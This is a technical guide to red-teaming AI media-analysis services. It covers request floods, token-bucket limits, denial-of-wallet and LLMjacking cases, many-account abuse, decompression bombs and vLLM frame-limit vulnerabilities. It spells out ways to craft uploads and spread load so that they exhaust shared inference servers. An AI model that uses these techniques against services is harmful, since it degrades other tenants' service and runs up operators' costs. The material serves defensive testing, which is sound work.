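# Red-Teaming AI Media-Analysis Services: Request Floods, Malicious Files, Tenant Separation and Model Integrity

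## What a media-analysis service is and what its security tests ask

A media-analysis service receives images, audio or video from its customers, runs AI models on them, and returns labels, transcripts, summaries or answers to questions. Businesses use such services to summarise recordings, spot threats in camera footage and monitor patients in medical rehabilitation, according to *Attacking AI Video Processing*, a guide from the security arm of Bureau Veritas, a testing and inspection company. The processors that run large models are expensive, so operators usually let many customers, called tenants, share them.

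A media-analysis service is at risk because it must decode large files in complicated formats, sent by strangers, on machines that also process everyone else's files. Red teaming is one way to find out how much harm this could cause. It is authorised testing in which the testers act as an attacker with a stated goal and level of access.

The examples use an invented service that accepts uploads of up to 200 MB, or a link from which it fetches the file itself. It passes 32 frames of each video to its model, regardless of the video's length. Each customer gets an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer's programs to the service, and may send 60 requests a minute with it. A customer can therefore send up to 12 GB of video a minute within these limits. All jobs run on one shared pool of accelerators, the processors (mostly GPUs) that do the models' arithmetic.

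### One video's way through the service

Suppose a shop owner sends the example service twenty minutes of camera footage, 150 MB at 24 frames a second, and asks for a summary.

Customers submit a file by uploading it or providing a link. Google's Gemini models accept video both ways. Google keeps uploaded files for 48 hours, with limits of 2 GB per file and 20 GB per project, and fetches up to 100 MB from an outside link at each request. An uploader controls every byte of the file. Tenants share the front end that accepts it and usually the storage behind it, so often only an access check prevents one customer from seeing another's footage. With a link, the customer also chooses an address, which one of the service's machines contacts from inside the operator's network. This can allow server-side request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a server into contacting an address that the attacker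 could not reach directly. vLLM's *Security*, the guide to a widely used open-source program for running models, advises operators to list the domains from which the server may fetch media and to disable redirects that could lead to other domains. The software described in NVIDIA's *vLLM Multimodal* is stricter by default and refuses any link whose host name resolves to a private address.

A worker, the process that handles this one job, then opens the file container. An MP4 or MOV file contains a video stream, some audio streams and perhaps subtitles, along with tables that record where each stream is and when each piece should play. The uploader controls all of this data, so the stated number of streams, picture size, frame rate and timestamps may be false. Google's *Video understanding* lists nine video formats that Google accepts, and each format a service accepts adds parsing software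 that an untrusted file can reach. Workers for different tenants may run on the same machine and share its processor time, memory and operating system.

The decoder then turns the compressed streams into raw pixels and sound samples. Video codecs (coding standards such as H.264) save space by storing most frames as differences from other frames. *RAPID* (Lee and Kim, 2026) describes the three usual kinds of frame. A decoder can rebuild an I-frame alone, but it needs earlier frames to rebuild a P-frame and sometimes needs frames from both sides to rebuild a B-frame. Because the decoder must first rebuild every frame that a requested frame depends on, a service that needs 32 of the shop's 28,800 frames decodes many more than 32.

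Decoding video takes up a large part of the processing time. Lee and Kim timed Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that takes pictures and text, on hour-long videos, and found that decoding took longer than processing the prompt at every sampling setting they tried. Some of that decoding is unnecessary. In three collections of test videos, between 38 and 53 per cent of frames on average were not used as a reference for any other frame, and Lee and Kim decoded up to 3.7 times as fast as the best existing software by skipping frames they did not need. The uploader chooses the codec, the resolution and the pattern of dependencies between frames, and so has considerable control over how much computation decoding takes, which is why attackers craft videos to exhaust a service. One of NVIDIA's set-ups runs decoding and the model in separate workers, which should make it easier to lock down the worker that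 handles raw files.

Sampling picks the frames the model processes. Video models commonly take evenly spaced frames because processing every frame takes too much computation, according to *Membership Inference Attacks Against Video Large Language Models* (2026). The shop's 32 frames are about 37 seconds apart. Some services let the customer adjust the sampling. Google, for example, samples one frame a second by default, but the customer can set a different rate or choose a section of the video. In the example service, the number of frames is fixed, and the uploader controls only what they contain.

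Other models transcribe the speech and read any text visible in the pictures, while ordinary software extracts the subtitles. In the pipeline that Bureau Veritas describes, a template then combines all of this into one long prompt, scene by scene, along with captions and the names of recognised objects. Most text subtitle formats set no limit on length, and text that would run off the screen can still enter the prompt. The uploader can write nearly every word that reaches the model this way, and all tenants typically share the transcription and text-reading models.

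The vision-language model reads the prompt and the frames and writes a summary. The service combines the summary with labels and timestamps, formats the result as the customer requested, and stores it. Results and logs from all tenants may be stored in the same databases. They include some of the uploader's words, which a web page or an engineer's log viewer may display weeks later.

### Inside the inference server

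Tenants share the most at the model step, which runs on an inference server. This software, such as vLLM or SGLang, loads a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves, and uses them to answer requests. The server sits between the web interface and the accelerator's low-level code, and handles admission, scheduling, memory and output, as *LLM-Emu* (2026) describes.

Language models process tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words. For pictures, a vision encoder cuts the image into square patches and converts them into tokens, so the work depends on the image's area. *Efficient Inference for Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the number of patches as H·W/P² for an image of H by W pixels with patches P pixels on a side, so doubling both sides of the image quadruples the number. Services often fix the number of tokens per frame instead. Google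 uses 66 tokens for a video frame at low resolution and 258 otherwise, plus 32 for each second of sound, or roughly 300 tokens per second of video at the higher setting. At that rate, twenty minutes of shop footage would use about 360,000 tokens. At 258 tokens a frame, the example service's 32 frames use 8,256 tokens, however long the video is. The cap on frames limits the model's work but not the decoder's, so a tester will look at how much work the decoder does.

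*A Matter of Stages* (2026) divides the model's work into three stages. The encoder processes the pictures. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt and produces the first token of its answer. It then generates the remaining tokens one at a time. (Engineers call this last stage "decode", which has nothing to do with decoding a video; "generation" is the safer word.)

To generate a token, the model uses two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token at every layer. The server stores these vectors in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. For one request, the cache grows in proportion to T × L × d, where T is the number of tokens so far, L the number of layers and d the width of the model's internal vectors. The caches of many simultaneous requests can total tens of gigabytes and take more accelerator memory than anything else, according to *LLMRunner* (2026). vLLM allocates this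 memory in fixed-size blocks from a pool shared by all requests, so one customer's long prompt leaves less for the others.

Requests also share the server's computation. A server must read the entire model from memory to produce one token, which makes serving a single customer at a time very wasteful, as *GAUSS* (2026) explains. Batching lets many requests share each read of the weights. Modern servers use continuous batching, in which finished requests leave the batch and waiting ones join after each token. The server generates the shop's summary alongside other customers' requests, and a long prompt from one of them can delay everyone's next token unless the server splits the prompt's prefill into chunks.

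Requests made at different times also share earlier work and model weights. By default, the server fingerprints each media item so that it can reuse earlier work when the same item comes back, according to vLLM's *Multimodal Inputs*. One copy of the weights stays in accelerator memory and may serve millions of requests, as *CloakLM* (2026) points out, so a change to that copy changes every tenant's results.

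### Four claims that a test could refute

A tester can do little with the statement that a service is secure. Each property has to become a claim that one observation could overturn. For the example service:

1. *Availability*: whatever one customer sends within its limits, other customers' ordinary requests still succeed in the promised time, and the operator's costs stay within budget.
2. *Containment of hostile files*: even if a file takes over the worker that opens it, that worker can read only its own job's input, write only its own job's result, and contact only what the job requires.
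3. *Separation of tenants*: no request made with one customer's key can read, alter or reveal another customer's files, prompts or results, directly or through indirect signs such as response times.
4. *Integrity of the model*: every answer comes from the approved weights running with the approved settings, and nobody outside the approval process can change either.

The first claim covers cost because an attacker can run up a service's bill without taking it down. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) count such "denial-of-wallet" attacks under availability in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*. The claim is false if even one short clip from another tenant times out while the tester's account stays under 60 requests a minute.

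The second claim is about what an attacker gains from a flaw in a decoder, assuming such flaws exist. If a worker can open a connection to another customer's storage, the claim is false, even if no file known at the time of the test could have let an attacker into the worker.

Separation is harder to define. SNIA's *multitenancy*, a dictionary entry from a storage-industry association, gives the ISO/IEC 17788 standard's definition, under which tenants, their computations and their data are "isolated from and inaccessible to one another". ITU's *Cloud computing*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency, goes further and says users in one tenancy should be completely unaware of users in another. The ITU also allows one customer to have several tenants, such as departments, but the example service has one per customer. No service with shared accelerators can meet the ITU's wording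 literally, because busy tenants slow each other down. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) lists that interference among the problems of dense sharing, along with a worse one, shared KV caches that let a malicious tenant reconstruct someone else's prompt. The third claim is therefore deliberately narrower than the ITU's: a tenant may notice that the service is busy, but must not learn what the others sent.

The fourth claim can fail without a sophisticated attack on the model. vLLM's guide warns that its API key protects only some of the server's functions. Functions that pause generation or update the weights are on the same network port and require no key. The guide tells operators to put a proxy in front of the server that lets through only what customers need. Without the proxy, the model's integrity depends on who can reach the port. The claim also fails if even one server's weight files have a different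 digest (a short fingerprint computed from a file) from the approved one.

### Three attackers

These claims mean little without a specified attacker. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list seven kinds of attacker for language-model systems, ranging from an insider to a user who can only send prompts. For a media-analysis service, the usual attacker is a paying customer with an ordinary API key. This attacker has read the public documentation, can send any file or request that the limits permit, and sees the answers, error messages and response times. They can make many trial requests but don't have the source code or internal addresses.

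A hostile file may come from someone other than the customer. When a video platform sends its users' clips for moderation, it submits them under its own key, so the service attributes strangers' files to a trusted account.

An insider is a stronger attacker. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe someone with privileged access to logs, prompts, stored data, model versions or deployment settings. This is the most relevant attacker for the fourth claim, because a customer should have no way to reach the weights. Insiders can include people the provider doesn't employ, because model providers often rent accelerators in other companies' data centres. *CloakLM* notes that these providers control the software but give up physical control of the hardware.

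The last attacker already controls a worker. None of the seven kinds of attacker in the survey starts from there, but the assumption is useful because testers don't have to find a new decoder flaw first. With the operator's agreement, they run their own program inside a worker and see how far it gets. Even an operator who has patched every known bug learns how much damage an attacker could do with the next one.

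### How red teaming differs from other tests

The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *red team exercise* as a simulated attempt, under real-world conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes. *Offensive Security for AI Systems* (Harguess and Ward, 2025) places security tests on a scale, with red teaming as the most thorough. A vulnerability assessment looks for known weaknesses without exploiting them. A penetration test exploits them, within a narrow scope and usually on a copy of the system. In a full red-team engagement, the testers pursue an objective by any means agreed in advance, often covertly. On this scale, an attempt to break out of one worker is a penetration test, though people commonly call it red teaming too. That broader usage is harmless as long as someone is playing an attacker with a definite goal.

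A vulnerability scan has no such goal. It might report that the example service runs an outdated decoder library without determining whether an upload can reach the library's flaw or what an attacker could access by exploiting it.

Load tests come closer to security tests, since they also push a service hard. *LLMRunner*, a load-testing tool, simulates realistic users and measures how the server performs under them. An operator can use the results to judge whether the service can handle legitimate demand. But an attacker doesn't need to behave like the average customer and will pick whichever permitted requests use the most resources. *AI security testing*, from the non-profit software security foundation OWASP, similarly separates testing function and performance from testing deliberate attacks.

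Researchers disagree about whether testing AI should be a separate discipline. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that it should not, because attackers target the weakest part of a system whether or not it contains a model. The paper cites a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on conventional ones. No conventional team in the review had exploited an AI component, and no AI team had reported scanning for or exploiting ordinary software flaws. The paper also discusses the opposing view, that AI fails in such different ways that the habits of cybersecurity would hold its testers back. That may be right for testing how a chatbot behaves towards users, but Sinha and colleagues have the better case for a media-analysis service, where an upload passes through a fetcher, a parser and a decoder before it reaches any model.

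Tests of whether the analysis is correct are separate from security tests. If a theft in the shop lasts thirty seconds and falls between two sampled frames, the summary will miss it. An accuracy test should catch that error, but all four claims still hold. Sending a description of the theft to the shop next door would break at least one of them, even if the description were perfect.

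## Request floods and usage limits

The example service allows 60 requests a minute to protect its availability, and a tester wants to know how much damage a customer can do within that limit. API exhaustion means sending requests to the service's programming interface (API) until a resource behind it runs out.

A request flood can do harm in three ways. It can exhaust the service's computing capacity, which makes every customer wait. It can use up one customer's quota, through a stolen key or a video platform's shared key, which locks out that customer without affecting the others. It can also run up costs, which is often called denial of wallet. In that case every request succeeds, and the operator or the customer gets an enormous bill.

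A defence against one of these effects can cause another. A service that rents more machines when it gets busy avoids saturation but pays to process the attacker's requests. A hard spending cap limits the bill but locks out any customer who reaches it.

### Why delay rises sharply near capacity

Consider one stage of the service, such as transcription, that can finish μ jobs a second on average, while λ new jobs arrive each second. In the simplest queue model, jobs arrive at random, vary randomly in length (both following an exponential distribution) and go through one at a time in order of arrival. The mean time from a job's arrival to its completion is then

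1/(μ − λ).

With μ = 10, the mean time is half a second at λ = 8, 2 seconds at 9.5 and 10 seconds at 9.9, so increasing arrivals by less than a quarter makes the delay twenty times longer. This happens because jobs arrive in clumps, and the stage can clear a clump only with its spare capacity, μ − λ, which at 9.9 is one job every ten seconds.

A customer who uses the full allowance of 60 requests a minute adds one job a second. If 8 jobs a second are already arriving, this doubles the mean time to one second. A second such customer raises arrivals to 10 a second, where the formula no longer applies because the queue keeps growing. Two ordinary keys could therefore overwhelm this stage without breaking any rule.

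The backlog also outlasts the flood. At 12 arrivals a second, it grows by 2 jobs a second and reaches 1,200 after ten minutes. When arrivals fall back to 8 a second, it shrinks by only 2 jobs a second, so it takes another ten minutes to clear.

Real services run many jobs in parallel, and their files vary more in length than this model allows, so the formula shows the shape of the curve better than it predicts actual delays. It does explain why the same attack can be harmless on one service and serious on another. An extra 1.5 jobs a second raises the mean time from 0.125 to 0.154 seconds if the stage started at λ = 2, but from 0.5 to 2 seconds if it started at λ = 8. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about attacks that slow down AI models in general. Whether extra work causes an outage depends on the system's spare capacity, existing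 limits and shared resources, as well as on how much work the attacker adds.

### The token bucket

Many services enforce a request limit with a token bucket. Its tokens are permits, unrelated to the tokens a language model reads.

1. Each API key has a bucket that holds at most b tokens and starts full.
2. New tokens arrive at r per second. When the bucket is full, any further tokens are lost.
3. Each request that goes through uses up one token.
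4. If the bucket is empty, the limiter refuses the request, usually with the standard web error "too many requests", or holds it until a token arrives.

In any period of t seconds, a customer can use at most the b tokens in the bucket at the start and the rt tokens that are added during it, so the limiter admits at most b + rt requests. With r = 1 and b = 10, that is 70 requests in a minute and 3,610 in an hour.

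The size of b determines how large a burst the service tolerates. A shop that uploads ten clips at closing time needs some burst allowance, but with b = 60 an attacker could send 120 requests in the first minute. A simpler limiter that counts requests and resets the count every minute has a similar weakness, because a customer can send 60 just before the reset and 60 just after it.

The bound applies to each bucket separately. If five front-end servers each keep their own bucket for the same key, a customer who spreads requests across them can get up to 5(b + rt) requests through. Testers should check this, because the documentation will give the limit the operator intended, which may differ from the one enforced.

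### What a limit should count

Suppose an ordinary request takes 0.2 seconds of one accelerator's time. A customer who sends sixty of these a minute uses 12 accelerator-seconds, or a fifth of one accelerator. Another customer sends sixty requests a minute that take 20 seconds each, which uses 1,200 accelerator-seconds and keeps 20 accelerators busy. The token bucket treats both customers alike, although the second uses a hundred times as much computation.

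Gu and colleagues distinguish floods, which rely on volume, from attacks in which one ordinary-looking input causes disproportionate work. Such inputs often pass limits on the number and size of requests. The effect can be very large in systems that let a model call other programs. Tech Times' *AI Agents Can Be Tricked Into Burning Cash* (2026) reports on a study, *Beyond Max Tokens*, in which chains of these calls raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times. Because the task still succeeded, a monitor that only checks whether answers are correct would miss the attack.

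An operator can count other things instead:

| Limit on | Example | What can still get through | Which honest customers it hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 60 a minute | Sixty very expensive jobs | Those with many tiny clips |
| Bytes | 1 GB a minute | Small files that need a lot of work | Those with large files that are cheap to analyse |
| Estimated cost | 60 accelerator-seconds a minute | Jobs that cost more than the estimate | Those who can't predict what a file will cost |
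| Concurrency (jobs in progress) | 4 at once | Steady, expensive use all month | Those with a large backlog to process |

Estimated accelerator time comes closest to what the operator wants to limit. The limiter can use the same bucket as before, with accelerator-seconds in place of requests. It deducts an estimate when the job arrives and corrects it when the job ends. The estimate can be wrong because the length and picture size stated in a file may be false, and a small file can expand enormously when decoded. The service therefore also has to measure the work as it happens and stop any job that exceeds its budget. This will sometimes stop a legitimate but unusual video.

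A limit's place in the pipeline also matters. Gu and colleagues separate caps on the work that enters a compute-intensive stage from caps on the results that leave it. If the example service returned at most ten labels per video, its answers would be short, but it would still do all the analysis behind them. The cap of 32 frames applies before the model runs, so it reduces the analysis itself. Such caps make a service less useful and less fair, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge, because a customer with a complicated scene reaches them sooner than one with an empty car park.

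A concurrency limit works without an estimate of how much compute each job will use. The average number of jobs in progress equals the arrival rate multiplied by the time each job takes, so one request a second at 20 seconds each means 20 jobs at once. If the service allows four, the customer occupies at most four accelerators, however much compute each job uses. Under the same limit, a customer with 500 recordings that each take 20 seconds to process would wait about 42 minutes, even if the rest of the pool were idle. Four accelerators running all month still add up to 2,880 accelerator-hours, so a concurrency limit doesn't replace a budget.

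I would expect a sound service to use several of these limits together, with the request count as a cheap outer check. <br>

### The two OWASP entries

OWASP has also moved beyond counting requests alone in its lists of common API risks. The 2019 list called the relevant entry "Lack of Resources and Rate Limiting". The 2023 edition renamed it "Unrestricted Resource Consumption" and added limits on running time, memory and the number of processes, according to ThreatX's *Unrestricted Resource Consumption* (2023).

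Under *API4:2023 Unrestricted Resource Consumption*, an API is vulnerable if any of the listed limits is missing or badly set. The harm includes outages and higher running costs. In one of the entry's scenarios, reproduced in *Unrestricted resource consumption*, a password-reset function sends text messages through an outside company at $0.05 each. An attacker's script requests tens of thousands of resets, and the operator loses thousands of dollars within minutes. A media-analysis service that pays an outside provider for each transcription is open to the same attack.

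OWASP's list for language-model applications has a separate entry, *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, which covers any application that lets users run "excessive and uncontrolled inferences" (an inference is one run of the model). The entry includes denial of service, denial of wallet and copying a model by collecting its answers. The remedies include quotas, timeouts, limits on queued work and graceful degradation, which means keeping part of the service running under heavy load.

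Unbounded Consumption rose from tenth place to sixth in the new edition of the LLM Top 10, which OWASP (2026) published on 3 August. This was the biggest climb on the list, according to the security firm Citadelo in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Citadelo says that limiting requests is no longer enough by itself, partly because multimodal models, which take pictures or sound as well as text, cost much more per request. Operators also need controls that count the model's tokens and hard spending caps, it says. The ranking is weaker evidence than the reasoning behind it, because expert votes carry three quarters of the weight and recorded incidents only one quarter.

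### Runaway bills in practice

In the best-documented recent cases of runaway cost, attackers took over a company's cloud account or stole its API key, then ran models at its expense. Security researchers call this LLMjacking. Most of these attackers want the computation, but the victim is billed just as it would be in a deliberate denial-of-wallet attack.

In 2024, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* described more than 85,000 requests that attackers made to Bedrock, Amazon's model service, 61,000 of them within three hours. By the winter of 2025–26, there was an organised trade in unauthorised access to AI servers. Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* describes a group that searched for poorly protected servers, checked that they worked and resold access to them. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that decoy servers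 recorded 35,000 attack sessions, or 972 a day.

The losses can be large. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Sugue (2026) gives the main figures in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*. Some victims ran up more than $100,000 in charges in a single day. In one incident, a reseller shifted almost $1 million of model costs to a company while charging its own customers about $60 a month for unlimited use. In another, attackers made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours.

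That last case amounts to more than 62,500 calls an hour. A limit of 60 requests a minute across the whole account would have allowed about 28,800 in eight hours. A spending cap checked against the bill only once an hour would help much less, because tens of thousands of calls could go through between checks. Caps work best if the service reserves money for each job before starting it, although this sometimes leaves part of a legitimate customer's budget unavailable until jobs finish.

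A cap also lets an attacker with a stolen key easily lock out its owner by using up the budget. The customer can reduce this risk by dividing the budget among several keys, so that a leaked key for one shop's cameras does not stop analysis for the others. This takes more administration, and a busy shop may run out while another has budget to spare.

### Attackers with many accounts

Per-customer limits depend on the service knowing who each customer is. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three campaigns that made over 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned. OpenAI disrupted a campaign with over 15,000 accounts on 28 July 2026, after it had grown for several weeks, according to The News International's *ChatGPT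 under attack?* (2026).

These campaigns aimed to copy the models, not to make them unavailable, but an attacker could flood a service from the same accounts. The exchanges Anthropic counted average fewer than 700 per account, which the example service's limit would allow in twelve minutes. Twenty thousand accounts could together send 20,000 requests a second without any of them exceeding the limit of one request a second.

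Operators can look for linked accounts using signs such as those Anthropic found: identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. They can also give new accounts small allowances until they have paid a few bills, and cap the share of the pool that new accounts may use together. These limits slow honest newcomers at first, and operators may mistake a reseller's unrelated customers for one attacker.

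Limits should also apply to the paying organisation as a whole. Sugue describes an attacker who kept creating and deleting accounts inside a victim's cloud environment while watching costs build up in the billing system. A per-account limit would have reset with each new account.

### Keeping an overloaded service usable

Customers' programs can prolong an overload. Suppose 8 new jobs arrive each second at a stage that can finish 10, and a flood delays them. If every customer's program gives up after two seconds and tries twice more, arrivals can reach 24 a second. The stage may keep working on jobs whose senders have stopped waiting, so this retry storm can continue after the attacker has left. Programs should wait longer after each failure, with some randomness so that they don't all retry together, and the service should recognise repeated jobs and avoid running them twice. Some customers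 will get their answers later than they would have with an immediate retry.

An asynchronous job queue removes one reason to retry. The service accepts the file, returns a job number at once and does the work later. This suits long videos, but it doesn't add capacity. An unlimited queue hides the overload until customers notice that their results are hours late. The operator therefore has to limit how many jobs each customer may queue and how often programs may check whether a job is ready.

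When the queue is full, the service must shed load, that is, refuse some work so that the rest finishes in time. It needs to refuse a file before decoding it, because decoding is much of the work. It can also degrade gracefully, perhaps by analysing 16 frames instead of 32. This serves more customers but may miss an event that appears only in the skipped frames, so the service should tell customers when it analyses fewer frames.

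Refusing work at random is unfair when one customer has caused the overload. Fair queueing gives each customer a separate queue and serves the queues in turn. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 jobs waiting when the shop submits one. If the service finishes 10 jobs a second, the shop waits about 100 seconds in a single queue, but only about two seconds with fair queueing and 20 active customers. Each turn should cover the same amount of work, because otherwise a customer with 20-second jobs gets a hundred times as much accelerator time as one with 0.2-second jobs.

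Fair queueing delays honest customers who submit large batches at busy times, which seems an acceptable drawback. It is much less effective against an attacker with many accounts. If the attacker spreads those 1,000 jobs over 1,000 accounts, the shop again waits about 100 seconds. Fair queueing also can't free an accelerator from a long job that is already running unless the server can pause that job.

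### Measuring the effect of a flood

Testing the availability claim requires two accounts, one for a simulated attacker and one for a simulated ordinary customer who submits the same short clip at regular intervals. Testers watch the customer's account for slow or failed requests, because the claim is about the effect on other customers. If the attacker's own requests slow down or fail, the limits may be working as intended.

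The testers first record the victim's response times before adding any load. They then raise the attacker's load, perhaps from 10 to 60 requests a minute in steps of 10, and hold each step until the victim's times settle, which can take many minutes near capacity. They stop at a ceiling agreed with the operator. Repeating the test at the same request rates with the files that take the most processing, within the rules, shows whether the limiter restricts the amount of processing or only the number of requests. Further runs can divide the load among several accounts.

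The victim's program has to send each clip on schedule, even if earlier answers haven't arrived. Suppose a clip is due every second and the service freezes for a minute. A program that waits for each answer records one slow request, whereas one that keeps to its schedule records about sixty. Averages also hide slow requests, so testers should report the median, the time within which 99 per cent of requests finish, and the share that fail.

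Once the load stops, the testers time how long the victim's results take to return to normal. If jobs now arrive at 8 a second and the stage can finish 10 a second, a backlog of 1,200 should clear in about ten minutes. A much longer recovery suggests a retry storm or workers still busy with abandoned jobs.

Testers should measure lockout and cost separately. For lockout, they exhaust one key's limit and check whether the same customer's other keys still work. For cost, they set a small spending cap on a test account, deliberately exceed it and record how much the service spends before it stops accepting jobs. They should also compare the accelerator time used with the amount charged to the account, since an attacker can drain the operator's budget while paying every bill if the jobs cost more to run than the service charges.

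## Small files that expand into large workloads

The example service rejects uploads over 200 MB, but this does little to limit the work an upload can cause. Compression shrinks a file by removing repetition, which decoding restores. Footage of an empty shop at night compresses very well because each frame is almost the same as the last, but the decoder still has to rebuild every frame at full size.

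### How much a file can grow

A raw colour frame needs three bytes per pixel, one each for red, green and blue. A 1920×1080 frame therefore takes 6.2 MB, and an 8192×4320 frame takes 106 MB, 17 times as much. A thousand decoded frames at the smaller size take 6.2 GB.

Ordinary footage also expands when decoded. The shop's twenty-minute video stores 28,800 frames in a 150 MB file, or about 5 KB per frame. If the video is 1920×1080, the fully decoded frames would fill 179 GB, about 1,200 times the size of the upload.

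A sensible service never holds all those frames at once, because the decoder can discard each frame as soon as nothing else needs it. Memory and computation therefore depend on different numbers:

memory ≈ K × W × H × c

decoding work ∝ N × W × H

W and H are the frame's width and height, K is the number of frames held at once, c is the number of bytes per pixel and N is the number of frames decoded. c is 3 for raw colour, or 12 if the software converts each colour value to a four-byte number for the model.

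The example service keeps 32 frames, which take 199 MB at 1920×1080 and 3.4 GB at 8192×4320. Its cap on frames therefore limits memory only if the service also caps resolution, and neither cap limits N.

### What an uploader can vary

Bureau Veritas tests video pipelines by making videos with unusual properties, a method it loosely calls fuzzing. Each property puts load on a different part of the service, so each needs its own check.

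| Property | Stage it loads | Check that bounds it |
|---|---|---|
| Width and height | Decoder, then vision encoder | Maximum pixels per frame |
| Frame rate | Decoder, and sampling if the service takes every nth frame | Maximum total frames, with sampling by time |
| Number of scenes | Captioning, text reading and the final prompt | Maximum scenes per video |
| Detectable objects | Object detector and any model that runs on each object | Maximum objects per frame |
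| Audio channels | Audio decoder and transcription | Mixing to one channel, or a budget of seconds × channels |
| Subtitle length | The language model's prompt | Maximum tokens, counted before the service builds the prompt |
| Timestamps | Sampling, and matching sound to pictures | Checks on range and order |

Memory use is proportional to the number of pixels, although Bureau Veritas describes the effect of larger dimensions as exponential. Doubling width, height and frame rate together increases decoding work eightfold, so testers should vary these properties together as well as one at a time.

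Sports footage may have 120 frames a second, so a high frame rate isn't suspicious in itself. Twenty minutes of such footage contain 144,000 frames. A service that samples every tenth frame would analyse 14,400 of them, compared with 2,880 from the shop's video. A service that samples once a second would analyse 1,200 from either, although its decoder would still do more work on the sports video.

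A video with many scenes can create a large workload even when the service caps the number of frames. In a slide show, every slide starts a new scene, and the file compresses very well because the picture stays the same until the next slide. Bureau Veritas notes that hundreds or thousands of scene changes can fit within any file-size limit. If the service detects scenes across the whole video and captions each one, its cap of 32 frames for the final model does not limit the captioning.

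The number of objects in each frame also multiplies the work. Suppose a second model examines every car the detector finds. With 300 cars in each of 32 frames, it runs 9,600 times. A cap of 50 objects per frame reduces this to 1,600, but the service then cannot count the cars in a full car park.

Surround sound commonly has six channels, so a service that transcribes them separately does six times the work. Mixing them into one channel avoids the extra work, but the mixing also needs testing. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU124865 Interpretation Conflict in vLLM* (2026) describes a flaw in vLLM's mixing that let a sender manipulate the results with specially made multichannel audio.

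For timestamps, Bureau Veritas tries values that are out of order, very large or negative. These matter because software often calculates one property from others. An older vLLM video loader worked out a video's duration by dividing the stated number of frames by the stated frame rate, both of which the uploader controls. Bureau Veritas also adds random errors like those in a bad television broadcast. The tester can then see whether a worker gives up on a damaged file promptly or keeps trying. (Files that corrupt a decoder's memory are a separate problem.)

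### A frame limit that covered only one input path

vLLM had a suitable limit on frames but did not apply it everywhere. A customer could send a video either as an ordinary file or as a series of JPEG stills inside the request. For a file, vLLM passed a limit to the decoder, 32 frames by default. For a series of stills, vLLM's code before the fix decoded every picture it received. A single request with thousands of stills could use up the server's memory and crash it for everyone. The flaw is number CVE-2026-34755 in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known software vulnerabilities.

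Corgea's *vLLM*, a security company's copy of the advisory, works through the memory use. A 640×480 picture takes about 921 KB once decoded, so 5,000 of them take 4.6 GB. The server then copied them all into one large array, which roughly doubled the total. These are small pictures, with about a seventh of the pixels of a 1920×1080 frame. (The advisory also says the 5,000 compressed pictures come to about 100 KB. That can't be right, because 20 bytes each would not even hold a JPEG's headers.)

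A limit of 60 requests a minute gives no protection here, since one request is enough.

vLLM fixed the flaw in version 0.19.0. The current vLLM code cuts the list of stills to the limit before decoding any of them. However, a request can still carry its own setting for the number of frames, which replaces the operator's. The operator should therefore treat 32 as a default and enforce the real maximum in the proxy in front of the server.

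In June 2026 a second entry, CVE-2026-5497, appeared for the same function. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-5497 Detail* (2026) lists versions "0.8.0 and later" as vulnerable, with no end point. Read literally, this means the fix in 0.19.0 failed.

The first fix had not failed, and the second entry is a duplicate. The CVE Program's *Unbounded Frame Count in video/jpeg Base64 Data URL Processing* (2026) lists only versions before 0.19.0 as affected in its version data, and it links to the same code change as GitLab's *CVE-2026-34755* (2026). An incomplete fix would have needed another change and a later fixed version. The timing also fits two reports of one bug, because the bug-bounty platform huntr reserved the second number on 3 April, the date GitLab gives for the first advisory. The entries disagree about whether the flaw began in version 0.7.0 or 0.8.0, but anyone running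 either version needs to upgrade.

The duplicate entries also have different severity scores. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-34755* gives 6.5 out of 10, while Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5497* gives a preliminary 7.5. The scores differ only because the first assumes the attacker needs an account. The 6.5 fits the example service better, since every customer there has a key. An operator who patches in order of score could treat one bug as two problems of different urgency.

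### Decompression bombs

A decompression bomb is a small file made to expand until it exhausts memory or disk space. For example, a 32 KiB PNG image can decode to 1 GiB, 32,768 times its size, according to *Image.ConstructorOptions.maxPixels* in the manual for Bun, a program that runs JavaScript.

Image libraries defend against this by limiting how many pixels an image can have. Pillow, a widely used Python library, issues a warning when an image exceeds its pixel limit and an error at twice the limit. vLLM uses the same error threshold, about 179 million pixels. At four bytes per pixel, an image just below that size takes 716 MB of memory, so the default mainly stops absurdly large images. A service whose largest legitimate image is 8192×4320 could set its limit at a fifth of the default. Bun similarly advises setting the limit to the largest image the operator accepts.

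The decoder may also need more memory than the finished picture. According to Bun, PNGs of one unusual shape need up to 20 bytes per pixel during decoding, five times the space of the result, so a memory budget based only on the output would be too small for them.

Pixel limits also fail when a library doesn't limit some other kind of expansion. NVD's *CVE-2026-40192* describes several versions of Pillow that read unlimited compressed data from images in FITS, a format astronomers use. Pillow's *12.3.0* release notes report a new limit in its PDF parser, which had lacked one since version 5.1.0. A media-analysis service rarely needs either format and can refuse both.

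NVD's *CVE-2026-22773 Detail* describes a tiny image that crashed vLLM servers running one family of vision models, so the dimension check needs a minimum as well as a maximum.

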